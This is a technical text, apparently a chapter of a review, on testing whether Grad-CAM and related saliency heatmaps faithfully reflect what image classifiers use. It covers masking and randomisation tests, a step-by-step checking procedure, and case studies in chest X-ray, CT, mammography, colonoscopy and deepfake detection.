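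Deletion and insertion tests check a finished heatmap. Englebert and colleagues used them for Poly-CAM, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) credits Petsiuk and colleagues with popularising them. Each test plots the class probability after every deletion or insertion step and uses the area under the curve as the score. A good map gives a small area for deletion, because the probability falls quickly, and a large area for insertion.

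Deletion tests whether the network needs the bright regions, and insertion tests whether those regions are enough. A map that highlighted only one of the bicycle's wheels would do well on insertion, but the early steps of deletion would have no effect.

Insertion areas mean little without a random order for comparison. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports insertion areas of 0.932 for Grad-CAM and 0.925 for Grad-CAM++ on a plant disease classifier. A random order scored 0.902, so the test was easy and the maps did only slightly better than chance.

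Elisha and colleagues point out that insertion and deletion don't measure whether an explanation separates a class from a similar one, so a heatmap that clearly beats a random one may still fail to do this. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that a network may reach the same score for a masked image through a different internal computation. A high insertion score therefore shows that a region is enough by itself to produce a high class score, but the network may have used that region differently in the full image.

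### Masked images are unlike the training data

The network wasn't trained on scans with black squares, so a drop in its confidence may be caused by the square itself instead of the missing evidence. Poolpol and colleagues measured this effect on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They ran the deletion test with several replacements for the removed patches. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better.

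| Replacement for the removed patches | Random order | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| The scan's lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| None (attention masking) | 0.512 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM looks no better than a random order when patches are blacked out, but it is clearly better when attention masking removes them from the transformer's calculation. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between the two methods, but the random order's score did. The black patches, which were far darker than anything in the scans, disrupted the prediction wherever they were.

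Convolutional networks have no direct equivalent of attention masking, so the tester has to replace the removed pixels, usually with a blurred copy, the average colour, or values interpolated from the neighbouring pixels. The choice of fill affects the result. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), random masks lowered a classifier's logit by 0.16 with blur and by 0.38 with the average colour. Kuturin and colleagues found that the advantage of one family of methods over random maps changed sign when they switched the fill from blur to the average colour. A result is much more convincing if it holds with two different fills.

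Retraining the network on masked images makes such images familiar to it, but Yang and colleagues object that the test is then run on a different network from the original. They also warn that the mask itself can reveal the class. If a heatmap marks a bird precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the network may recognise.

### Randomising the network's weights

Some attribution maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a trained network nor training data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the new maps with the original map. In a second test, they retrained networks on shuffled labels.

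Grad-CAM passed both tests because its maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed, no matter how many layers had random weights. The online workers in Selvaraju and colleagues' studies had judged Guided Grad-CAM.

*FedXCrop* (2026) gives an example from a network that classifies crop diseases. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM's original and new maps was 0.39 after randomising only the classifier at the end of the network, and 0.18 after randomising all the weights. For SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was still 0.81 after randomising the classifier and the last block of features, so its maps evidently depended heavily on the image itself.

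Passing this test shows that a map depends on the network, but not that the map is correct. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, yet it highlighted parts of the image that the masked VGG could not use. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient, and recommends several random runs in case two maps look alike by chance.

The amount of change is also a poor way to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two unrelated noise maps never resemble each other. A faithful map should keep some of its pattern after randomization. If the early layers don't respond to the plain surface of a lake, the lake can't affect later layers, trained or random. Grad-CAM's feature maps also stay the same when only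 the head has random weights, which may explain part of the 0.39 in *FedXCrop*.

For someone with a finished classifier, changing the head's weights and recomputing the heatmap is most useful for finding mistakes in the code. If the map stays identical, it contains no information about how the head uses the features.

### Networks with a known answer

The masked VGG and DiFull tests don't rely on human outlines or artificial gaps in the image, because any brightness on the disconnected regions is an error. Other tests place known evidence in the image. Yang and colleagues use networks that respond to a known trigger, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label.

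These tests can reveal a fault in a method, but they can't check a particular map from another network. For example, the fault that averaging causes in Grad-CAM on the masked VGG doesn't occur at the last layer of an ordinary ResNet. The tests are most useful for choosing a method, but its maps still need testing on the network they explain.

### A procedure for testing a map

The following steps begin with the cheapest checks:

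1. Record the target layer, the differentiated score and the normalisation, including any small constant in its denominator.
2. Inspect the map's range before normalisation and compare it with the range for other images. A blank or unusually faint map can indicate the wrong layer or, if the score is a probability, saturation. Kuturin and colleagues got completely blank maps from the transformer version of Grad-CAM for seven of their 200 edited photographs.
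3. Compare maps from two or three layers. If a highlight appears at only one of them, treat it as a guess until a masking test supports it.
4. Compute the map for the closest rival class. A region that is bright in both maps may be shared evidence.
5. Mask the marked region and record the change in the score. Then do the same for several random regions of equal size and similar shape, and repeat the comparison with a second fill.
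6. Repeat the test over many images, chosen before anyone has seen their maps. Average the differences and calculate a confidence interval, treating images of the same patient or scene as a group.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network identifies a bird species with a confidence of 0.92. The raw map's values are in the normal range. The maps from the last two blocks both highlight the wing, while the map for the second-highest-scoring class highlights the body. Blurring the tenth of the image highlighted for the predicted species lowers the confidence to 0.55, whereas blurring a random tenth lowers it to 0.89 on average.

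| Blurred region | Confidence | Fall in confidence | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | – | – |
| Marked tenth | 0.55 | 0.37 | 2.24 |
| Random tenth | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The marked region clearly mattered more than a typical region of the same size. Log-odds make images easier to compare when some probabilities are close to 1. If the rival species' probability rose from 0.05 to 0.41 when the wing was blurred, the wing also mattered to the choice between the two species.

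A weakness of this control is that most random regions in a photograph of a bird contain only background, so any map that highlights the bird would probably pass. A harder control is to blur an equally large part of the bird outside the marked region. If that lowered the confidence to 0.57, the map would have correctly highlighted the bird, but there would be little evidence that the wing mattered more than the rest of the bird.

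Jaheen uses a similar test to check whether mammography classifiers rely on the lesion. It measures the effect of filling in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, then subtracts the average effect of filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The test doesn't involve a heatmap, so it can show whether a classifier uses the lesion even when the heatmap is unreliable.

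### When to reject a map

Suppose that blurring the marked tenth lowers the confidence from 0.92 to 0.90, and blurring a random tenth lowers it to 0.89. On this test, the map is no better than chance. Before rejecting it, the tester should check for duplicate evidence, like the bicycle's second wheel, by showing the network only the marked region. If the confidence is no higher than for a random region shown alone, the map shouldn't be used to explain this prediction, even if it looks sensible.

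The comparison is also only informative if the network responds to the image. Kuturin and colleagues first used a detector that called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no map beat a random one. On a better detector, 12 of 17 maps beat a random one, but none of the Grad-CAM variants did. Failing to beat a random map in one experiment doesn't prove that a map contains no information.

The same detector also produced a clearer case for rejecting heatmaps. On 60 fully generated images, blurring the regions that the transformer version of Grad-CAM ranked highest changed the detector's score less than blurring random regions did, and the difference was larger than chance would explain. Kuturin and colleagues tried only blur on this detector. A second fill might change the result, but until one is tested, these maps shouldn't serve as evidence of what the detector used.

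Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*, show why the random control is needed. They tested a classifier of colonoscopy images on 1,000 images of polyps, masking the brightest fifth of each map and, separately, random areas of the same size. The random masks also lowered the polyp logit, so a drop after masking the highlighted region isn't enough to show that the map marks the evidence the classifier used.

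Comparing methods can also reveal a possible mistake in the calculation. Among the 172 images that the colonoscopy classifier scored at least 0.90, the map's highest point was outside the polyp in 50.6% with Grad-CAM and 5.8% with HiResCAM. The classifier was an EfficientNet-B0, on which the two methods should normally agree at the input to the final pooling. The disagreement suggests that the maps came from a different point in the network or that the code contained an error. In either case, the calculation would need correcting before drawing conclusions about Grad-CAM itself.

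### Recommendations for computational pathology

Computational pathology uses AI to analyse microscope images of tissue. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) review more than 100 studies and recommend that anyone using Grad-CAM report the target layer. They also recommend randomising the weights or labels, running insertion and deletion tests, comparing the maps with experts' annotations, and checking that the maps are stable across hospitals. For masking tests, they suggest blurring the tissue, filling the masked area with neighbouring tissue or varying the stain colours, and advise against black or solid-coloured masks.

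Innani and colleagues also want studies to report at least one gradient-based method and one perturbation-based method, such as occlusion, and to describe where the two methods disagree. It is important to choose methods from different families because similar methods can agree as a result of a shared fault. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, for example, both give each channel a single weight.

A heatmap's stability across hospitals is harder to interpret, because a faithful map should change with the stain if the network relies on stain colour. When a map changes, the tester therefore needs to check whether the predictions changed too, since the instability can come from the network itself.

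The recommendations separate a heatmap's faithfulness to the classifier from its usefulness to a pathologist. Suppose a map highlights the edge of a slide, and covering the edge changes the prediction. The map passes the masking test and reveals a fault in the classifier, which is relying on the edge. A pathologist would learn nothing about the disease from this map, but anyone who rejected it because it looks wrong would miss the fault.

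## Medical scans and other complex data

Grad-CAM earned its reputation mostly on photographs with one or two large objects. In a medical scan, the finding may be a few pixels wide, scattered over both lungs, or visible only as a change in texture. Each of these properties causes a problem at a particular step of the Grad-CAM calculation.

| Property of the data | Step that fails | Usual result |
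|---|---|---|
| Small findings | Reading one value per cell from the target layer | A highlight much larger than the finding |
| Scattered findings | Normalisation and upsampling | Weak findings disappear and neighbouring ones merge |
| Thin or irregular shapes | Upsampling and thresholding | A rounded blob that covers healthy tissue |
| Several labels per image | Weighting whole channels, when several findings activate the same ones | Similar maps for different labels |
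| Three dimensions | Averaging the gradients over the whole volume | Highlights in the wrong organ or slice |
| Fine texture | Normalisation, when the evidence is spread evenly | A blank or patchy map |

Normalisation can hide evidence for a class. If one lung nodule gives its cell a value of 10 and another gives its cell 2, the second has a brightness of 0.2 and disappears from any display with a higher threshold. Evenly spread evidence is lost completely. If a faint texture covers the whole image and raises the score equally at every position, subtracting the minimum leaves zero everywhere, so the heatmap is blank.

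For three-dimensional scans, the software can normalise the heatmap over the whole volume or over each slice separately. Normalising each slice separately gives almost every slice a bright spot, including slices that contributed almost nothing to the class score.

Heatmaps are also harder to check on scans than on photographs. In *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) reviewed 75 studies and noted that there is usually no correct explanation to compare with. They concluded that the most popular methods may not be the best ones for brain scans. Studies that check heatmaps against experts' outlines or artificial lesions are therefore more informative than the many papers that only display heatmaps.

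### The chest X-ray benchmark

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heatmaps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines and measured how well other radiologists matched those outlines. The methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation, occlusion and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

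The classifiers reported several findings at once. The benchmark used ten of them:

- airspace opacity
- atelectasis (partly collapsed lung)
- cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart)
- consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material)
- oedema
- an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest
- lung lesions
- pleural effusion (fluid around the lung)
- pneumothorax (air around the lung)
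- support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers

Two radiologists outlined every finding in a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients to create the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference was the human benchmark. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, their highest average overlap for any finding was only 0.72, for cardiomegaly.

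Saporta and colleagues measured how much the thresholded heatmap overlapped with the reference outline. They also measured the hit rate, the share of cases in which the heatmap's highest point fell inside the outline. Both measures covered only X-rays in which the finding was present.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally located the findings best, so this combination was compared with the radiologists. Its overlap was significantly lower than theirs for five of the ten findings, and its hit rate was significantly lower for seven.

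| Finding | Grad-CAM's overlap, relative to the radiologists' | Grad-CAM's hit rate, relative to the radiologists' |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Lung lesion | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
| Atelectasis | Significantly higher | Not significantly higher |
| Consolidation | 128.1% higher | Not significantly higher |

Lung lesions had the largest gap on both measures, although the hit rate estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 35.3% to 91.7%. Grad-CAM also located support devices poorly, even though the network detected them very well. Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists' points.

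Saporta and colleagues then tested how overlap depends on a finding's size and shape. They scaled each property from 0 to 1 and fitted a separate regression for each. Grad-CAM's overlap rose by 0.566 from the smallest findings to the largest, fell by 0.425 from the most compact to the most elongated, and fell by 0.256 from the most rectangular to the least. The number of separate areas had no significant effect, although the heatmaps often merged several areas into one.

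Part of the size effect comes from the overlap score, which drops more for small regions when they are shifted by the same distance. Shifting a 20-pixel square sideways by 10 pixels reduces its overlap with the original to 0.33, while the same shift leaves a 200-pixel square at 0.90. But the radiologists were scored the same way, and Grad-CAM fell furthest behind them on small and complex findings, so the measure alone can't explain the gap.

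The maps in the benchmark were averages over several trained versions of the network. Maps from the best single version overlapped less with the reference for all ten findings, so using only one network will probably give somewhat worse results.

### A fault in the map or in the network

A heatmap may localise a finding poorly because the map misrepresents the network, because the network used something other than the finding, or both. Saporta and colleagues could not separate these causes, and measuring overlap with an outline is never enough on its own to do so.

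DenseNet-121 ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer, so averaging the gradients at the input to the pooling does no harm. If the maps were computed there, something else must have caused the failures.

Saporta and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid caused the low hit rate for support devices. They report a 14-by-14 grid stretched over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 143 pixels wide. If a straight vertical tube 20 pixels wide crosses the brightest cell at a random distance from its edge, it covers the cell's centre, where the upsampled map peaks, only 14% of the time. A map could peak in the right cell every time and still have a very low hit rate, so the result for support devices is weak evidence that the network relied on other parts of the image.

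However, chest X-ray classifiers sometimes rely on features other than signs of disease. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (Draelos and Carin, 2021) describes an earlier study in which CAM showed that a pneumonia classifier relied on metal tokens and image processing. These differed between hospitals, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

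The result for consolidation shows a further problem with overlap. Grad-CAM's overlap was more than double the radiologists', but its hit rate was not significantly higher. Consolidation often has vague borders, and radiologists trained in different places may draw them differently. Grad-CAM's overlap was probably higher because its blobs happened to be similar in extent to the reference outlines, not because it located the disease more reliably.

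Separating the two causes requires changing the image. Filling in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, as Jaheen did for mammograms, tests whether the network used the lesion. If this lowers the score much more than filling in a same-shaped patch of healthy tissue does, but the heatmap is dark over the lesion, the heatmap is wrong. If neither change noticeably affects the score, the network probably relied on something else.

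Saporta and colleagues also found that overlap rose with the network's confidence for all ten findings, although the rank correlation over all the findings together was weak, at 0.285. The analysis included findings the network missed, and it blanked every map whose probability was below a cut-off. A blank map has no overlap with a real finding, so this rule creates some of the correlation. When the analysis used hits instead of overlap, and only X-rays that contained the finding, the correlation was positive for just four of the ten. High confidence is therefore a modest reason to expect the highlight near the finding, and it does not replace a masking test.

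### Chest CT scans

Computed tomography (CT) produces a stack of cross-sections through the body. To apply Grad-CAM to these volumes, Draelos and Carin averaged each channel's gradients over height, width and depth. They compared the result with HiResCAM on AxialNet, a network that scores a chest CT scan for 80 abnormalities. AxialNet processes the scan in 135 groups of three slices, applies the same fully connected layer to each group and averages the scores. For this design, HiResCAM provably gives the exact contribution of each location on the last convolutional layer's grid, so Grad-CAM is wrong about those contributions wherever the two maps disagree.

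The paper shows six correct positive predictions from one trained network. For ground-glass opacity (a hazy patch in the lung), opacity and aspiration, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM made it look as if the network had used the heart or the body wall. For honeycombing, interstitial lung disease and atherosclerosis of the great vessels, both methods gave reasonable maps. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* shows the same fault in Grad-CAM maps of two lung findings from the same network.

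Draelos and Carin suspect that some channels respond to light-grey tissue. These lung abnormalities are light grey, but the heart is even lighter. Suppose such a channel has an activation of 4 at the heart and 2 at the abnormality, and the head gives it a weight of 0 at the heart and 0.5 at the abnormality. HiResCAM assigns 0 to the heart and 1 to the abnormality. Grad-CAM averages the weights over these two positions to get 0.25, so it assigns 1 to the heart and 0.5 to the abnormality.

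In AxialNet, the problem comes from averaging the gradients over positions within a slice. Averaging over depth is harmless because the network uses the same final weights for every group of slices, so the gradients don't change with depth. In a network that flattened the whole volume into one fully connected layer, averaging over depth could cause problems too.

These selected examples don't show how often Grad-CAM highlights the wrong organ. To get a better idea, Draelos and Carin used the test set of 7,209 scans to calculate what percentage of the highlighted values fell inside the organs where each abnormality was present.

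| Training of AxialNet | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormality labels only | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| Labels and a penalty for using the wrong organs | 21.4% | 27.6% |

With ordinary training, the two methods were almost equal on average, although averages can hide large differences between individual scans. A clear gap appeared only after Draelos and Carin added a training penalty calculated from the HiResCAM maps. The six examples also come from the network trained with this penalty. HiResCAM is exact for this network, so the penalty did change which positions the network used, but it also makes the network an especially favourable case for HiResCAM.

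In another of their examples, the network without the penalty gave an overweight patient a high score for atherosclerosis, and HiResCAM highlighted the fat in the body wall. Body fat is a risk factor for atherosclerosis, so the network had apparently learned to use it as a shortcut. It gave a lower score to a thinner patient with obvious signs of the disease. The HiResCAM map looked odd but was correct, and it revealed a fault in the network. Someone with only a Grad-CAM map could not have told whether the highlight on the body wall showed a real fault like this one or was a false alarm.

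Even an exact map on AxialNet's grid is only a rough guide to the organ. The published code adds four convolutions without padding, which shrink the grid for each group of slices to 6 by 6 positions. By the usual receptive-field calculation, the outermost positions are centred almost a third of the way into the slice, but stretching the grid over the full slice moves their values to the edge. The tissue under a highlight may therefore not have produced it, and only covering that tissue would show whether it did.

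Poolpol and colleagues found the opposite ranking for breast MRI, with Grad-CAM beating HiResCAM on both tests. They used a vision transformer that processes a three-dimensional scan slice by slice, and they removed patches from the calculation by attention masking.

| Order of the patches | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.583 |
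| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.637 |

HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover this transformer, and individual gradients may be noisy enough for averaging to help. In the malignant example, Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than the others, so the sharper map was not the better guide to what affected the score. The evidence comes from only 116 test scans and a network that classified 57% of them correctly, but it is a good reason not to assume the CT result holds for every three-dimensional model.

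### Scans with a known or outlined target

In synthetic data, the location of the abnormality is known. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) used a synthetic dataset to measure how much each method's map overlapped with the abnormal region. CAM scored 10.4% and Grad-CAM 30.7%. Two generative methods, which learn to produce an image of the change between the classes, scored 87.2% and 91.4%.

The comparison shows that Grad-CAM is a poor way to outline an abnormality when a method trained for that purpose is available. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a classifier can reach the right answer from one corner of a lesion, and a faithful map would then cover only that corner. A generative method has to reproduce the whole difference between the classes, including parts the classifier never needed.

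Colonoscopy images contain real lesions that have been outlined. In the audit by Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, Grad-CAM missed the polyp in 50.6% of the confident predictions, while always choosing the centre of the image would have missed it in 47.1%. Grad-CAM therefore located the polyps no better than a rule that ignores the image's content. That rule succeeds about half the time because colonoscopists tend to keep polyps near the centre of the view.

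The network's training may also explain the misses. Of its 721 positive training images, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed before removal, and only 19 showed ordinary polyps. All 1,000 images in the heatmap audit showed ordinary polyps. In a separate test, the network recognised 98% of the dyed polyps but only two of six ordinary ones. The network may well have learned to look for signs of the procedure. If so, a heatmap that accurately showed what the network relied on would often miss the polyp.

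Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco also trained three network designs three times each and computed maps for the same 172 images. Grad-CAM's miss rate ranged from 10.5% to 93.0%, and HiResCAM's from 2.3% to 65.7%. A miss rate from one trained network is therefore weak evidence about the method in general. Studies that compare heatmap methods need several training runs, even if the networks have similar accuracy.

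In tissue images, the evidence is often a texture made of many cells rather than a single object. Innani and colleagues warn that Grad-CAM can highlight the background or imaging artefacts, and that its faithfulness varies between datasets and tasks. In the prostate study by Krebs and colleagues, the pathologist found that both CAM and HiResCAM picked out cancer patterns, but that CAM also picked out patterns of non-cancerous tissue. This is a reason to look at negative values, which Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes. In these images, the regions that counted against cancer can be as informative as the regions that counted for it.

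### What a blank map can mean

In *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules*, Dahes (2025) applied Grad-CAM to networks that classify mammograms as normal, benign or malignant. One of them, based on ConvNeXt-Tiny, had an accuracy of 96.5% but classified some malignant cases as normal with high confidence. In the examples shown, the heatmaps had no relevant activation. Dahes calls this "blindness" and attributes the errors to it.

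The network may have failed to detect the cancers, but the maps can't establish this because the paper does not specify the target layer or the class that they explain. A map for "malignant" with no highlight would suggest that the network found nothing suspicious, but a map for "normal" should not highlight a tumour anyway, since a tumour should lower that score.

The network also ends in a softmax layer, so the maps may be based on a class's probability rather than its raw score. If they are, the gradients can shrink to almost zero when the network is almost certain that a mammogram is normal. The map for either class can then be dark even if the network detected a tumour.

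These are the main causes of a blank map and the numbers that distinguish them:

| Cause | What the saved numbers look like | What follows for the scan |
|---|---|---|
| No net support for the class | Ordinary gradients, but a weighted sum of zero or less everywhere | On this layer, the map has no region to offer as support |
| Saturated probability | Tiny gradients for the probability, ordinary ones for the logit | Nothing, until the map is recomputed from the logit |
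| Wrong layer or branch | Gradients of exactly zero for every image | Nothing, because the score doesn't depend on the displayed positions |
| Cancelled gradients | Large gradients at single positions, but channel means near zero | Evidence may be present, and HiResCAM may show it |
| Evenly spread evidence | Positive values that are nearly equal everywhere | The whole image supported the class |
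| One extreme value | A single high peak, perhaps on a label at the border | Weaker evidence elsewhere is hidden by the colour scale |

Most of these can be told apart by saving the gradients and the weighted sum before the ReLU. For a missed cancer, the most useful maps are those for the "malignant" logit and for the difference between the "malignant" and "normal" logits. If the first map highlights the tumour, the network detected something there, but other evidence outweighed it. If both maps are truly empty, the next step is to cover the tumour and rerun the network. If the score stayed the same, that would support Dahes's interpretation.

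In this dataset, the evidence for "normal" could plausibly be spread evenly across the image. Normal mammograms made up only 7.6% of the images, so Dahes augmented only this class, raising its share to 33.1%. If augmentation left a faint trace over the whole image, the network could have learned to associate that trace with "normal", and no part of the breast would stand out in the heatmap.

A colourful map on a healthy scan can be just as misleading. Draelos and Carin give the example of a map with the values −3, 1, −4 and 1. These add up to −5, so the scan as a whole counts against the abnormality. But the ReLU and normalisation turn the values into 0, 1, 0 and 1, so half of the heatmap has maximum brightness. Heatmaps for negative predictions need the same colour scale for every scan, or at least the raw range printed beside them.

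### Several labels in one image

A nearly blank map is sometimes correct. Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, trained a network to list which of 85 types of LEGO brick were visible in a photograph. Each photograph showed at most ten bricks. With an ordinary loss function, the network quickly learned to call every type absent, because that answer is nearly always right. The Grad-CAM map for a brick it confidently called absent was dark except for one corner. According to the map, almost nothing in the photograph had raised that brick's score, as one would expect from a network that calls every type absent.

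Changing the loss to penalise missed bricks more heavily made the network detect bricks again, but most feature maps in the last convolutional layer now responded to all the bricks with similar strength. Grad-CAM's channel weights can't separate a red brick from a blue one if every channel responds equally to both, although weights that vary by position could in principle.

The network was also weak. It labelled 84.7% of the brick types correctly, but calling every type absent would have been right at least 88% of the time. Its feature maps may have been similar because it had not yet learned to tell the bricks apart, in which case the unselective heatmaps were faithful. Even so, when Cian and colleagues asked people which of two explanation methods inspired more trust in the network, 80% chose Grad-CAM, so people can evidently find the heatmaps convincing even when the network performs poorly.

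This problem is more serious in medical classifiers with many labels, because findings often occur together. Fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart may activate some of the same channels, so the map for one can also highlight the other. A quick check is to compare the maps for all the labels the network reported. If they look almost the same, none of them should be used to locate a particular finding. Covering each highlighted area in turn and recording every label's logit then shows whether the area affected one finding or all of them.

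### Generated and manipulated faces

Detecting artificial faces relies on fine texture, and there is no correct region for a heatmap to highlight. In *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection*, Korchi and Waga (2026) trained two networks to distinguish photographs of real people from faces made by an image generator. A small network trained from scratch reached 84.15% validation accuracy, and a pretrained MobileNetV2 reached 95.90%. For the same face, Grad-CAM highlighted a small area near the eyes with the small network and a broad area of the upper face with MobileNetV2.

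The small network's last convolutional layer has a grid of 28 by 28 positions, while MobileNetV2's has 7 by 7. Each cell in MobileNetV2's map is four times as wide, so its highlight would be broader even if both networks had used the same detail. The broader highlight is therefore not enough to show that the two networks rely on different signs of forgery. Averaging the small network's map over blocks of four by four cells before enlarging it would make the comparison fairer.

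Gradient averaging does not explain the difference. MobileNetV2 applies global average pooling directly after the convolutional part, so averaging leaves its gradients unchanged. The small network has a max pooling layer there instead, which passes the gradient only to the largest value in each two-by-two block. Averaging can therefore brighten the other positions in the block, which would widen the small network's highlight, but that highlight was the narrower one. Both networks also have ReLUs in their later fully connected layers, so neither map is an exact division of the score.

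Korchi and Waga warn against treating the highlighted area as a verified sign of manipulation. The generator produced the entire image for each artificial face in their dataset, so an expert could not correctly outline a manipulated region. The real and artificial faces also came from different sources, so a network could separate them by compression or colour without learning anything about forgery.

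Edited photographs allow a proper test when the boundary of the altered region is known. In Kuturin and colleagues' test, the transformer version of Grad-CAM rarely found the altered region. An investigator who wants to know where someone altered a face should use a method trained to locate edits, and use Grad-CAM only to study the detector.
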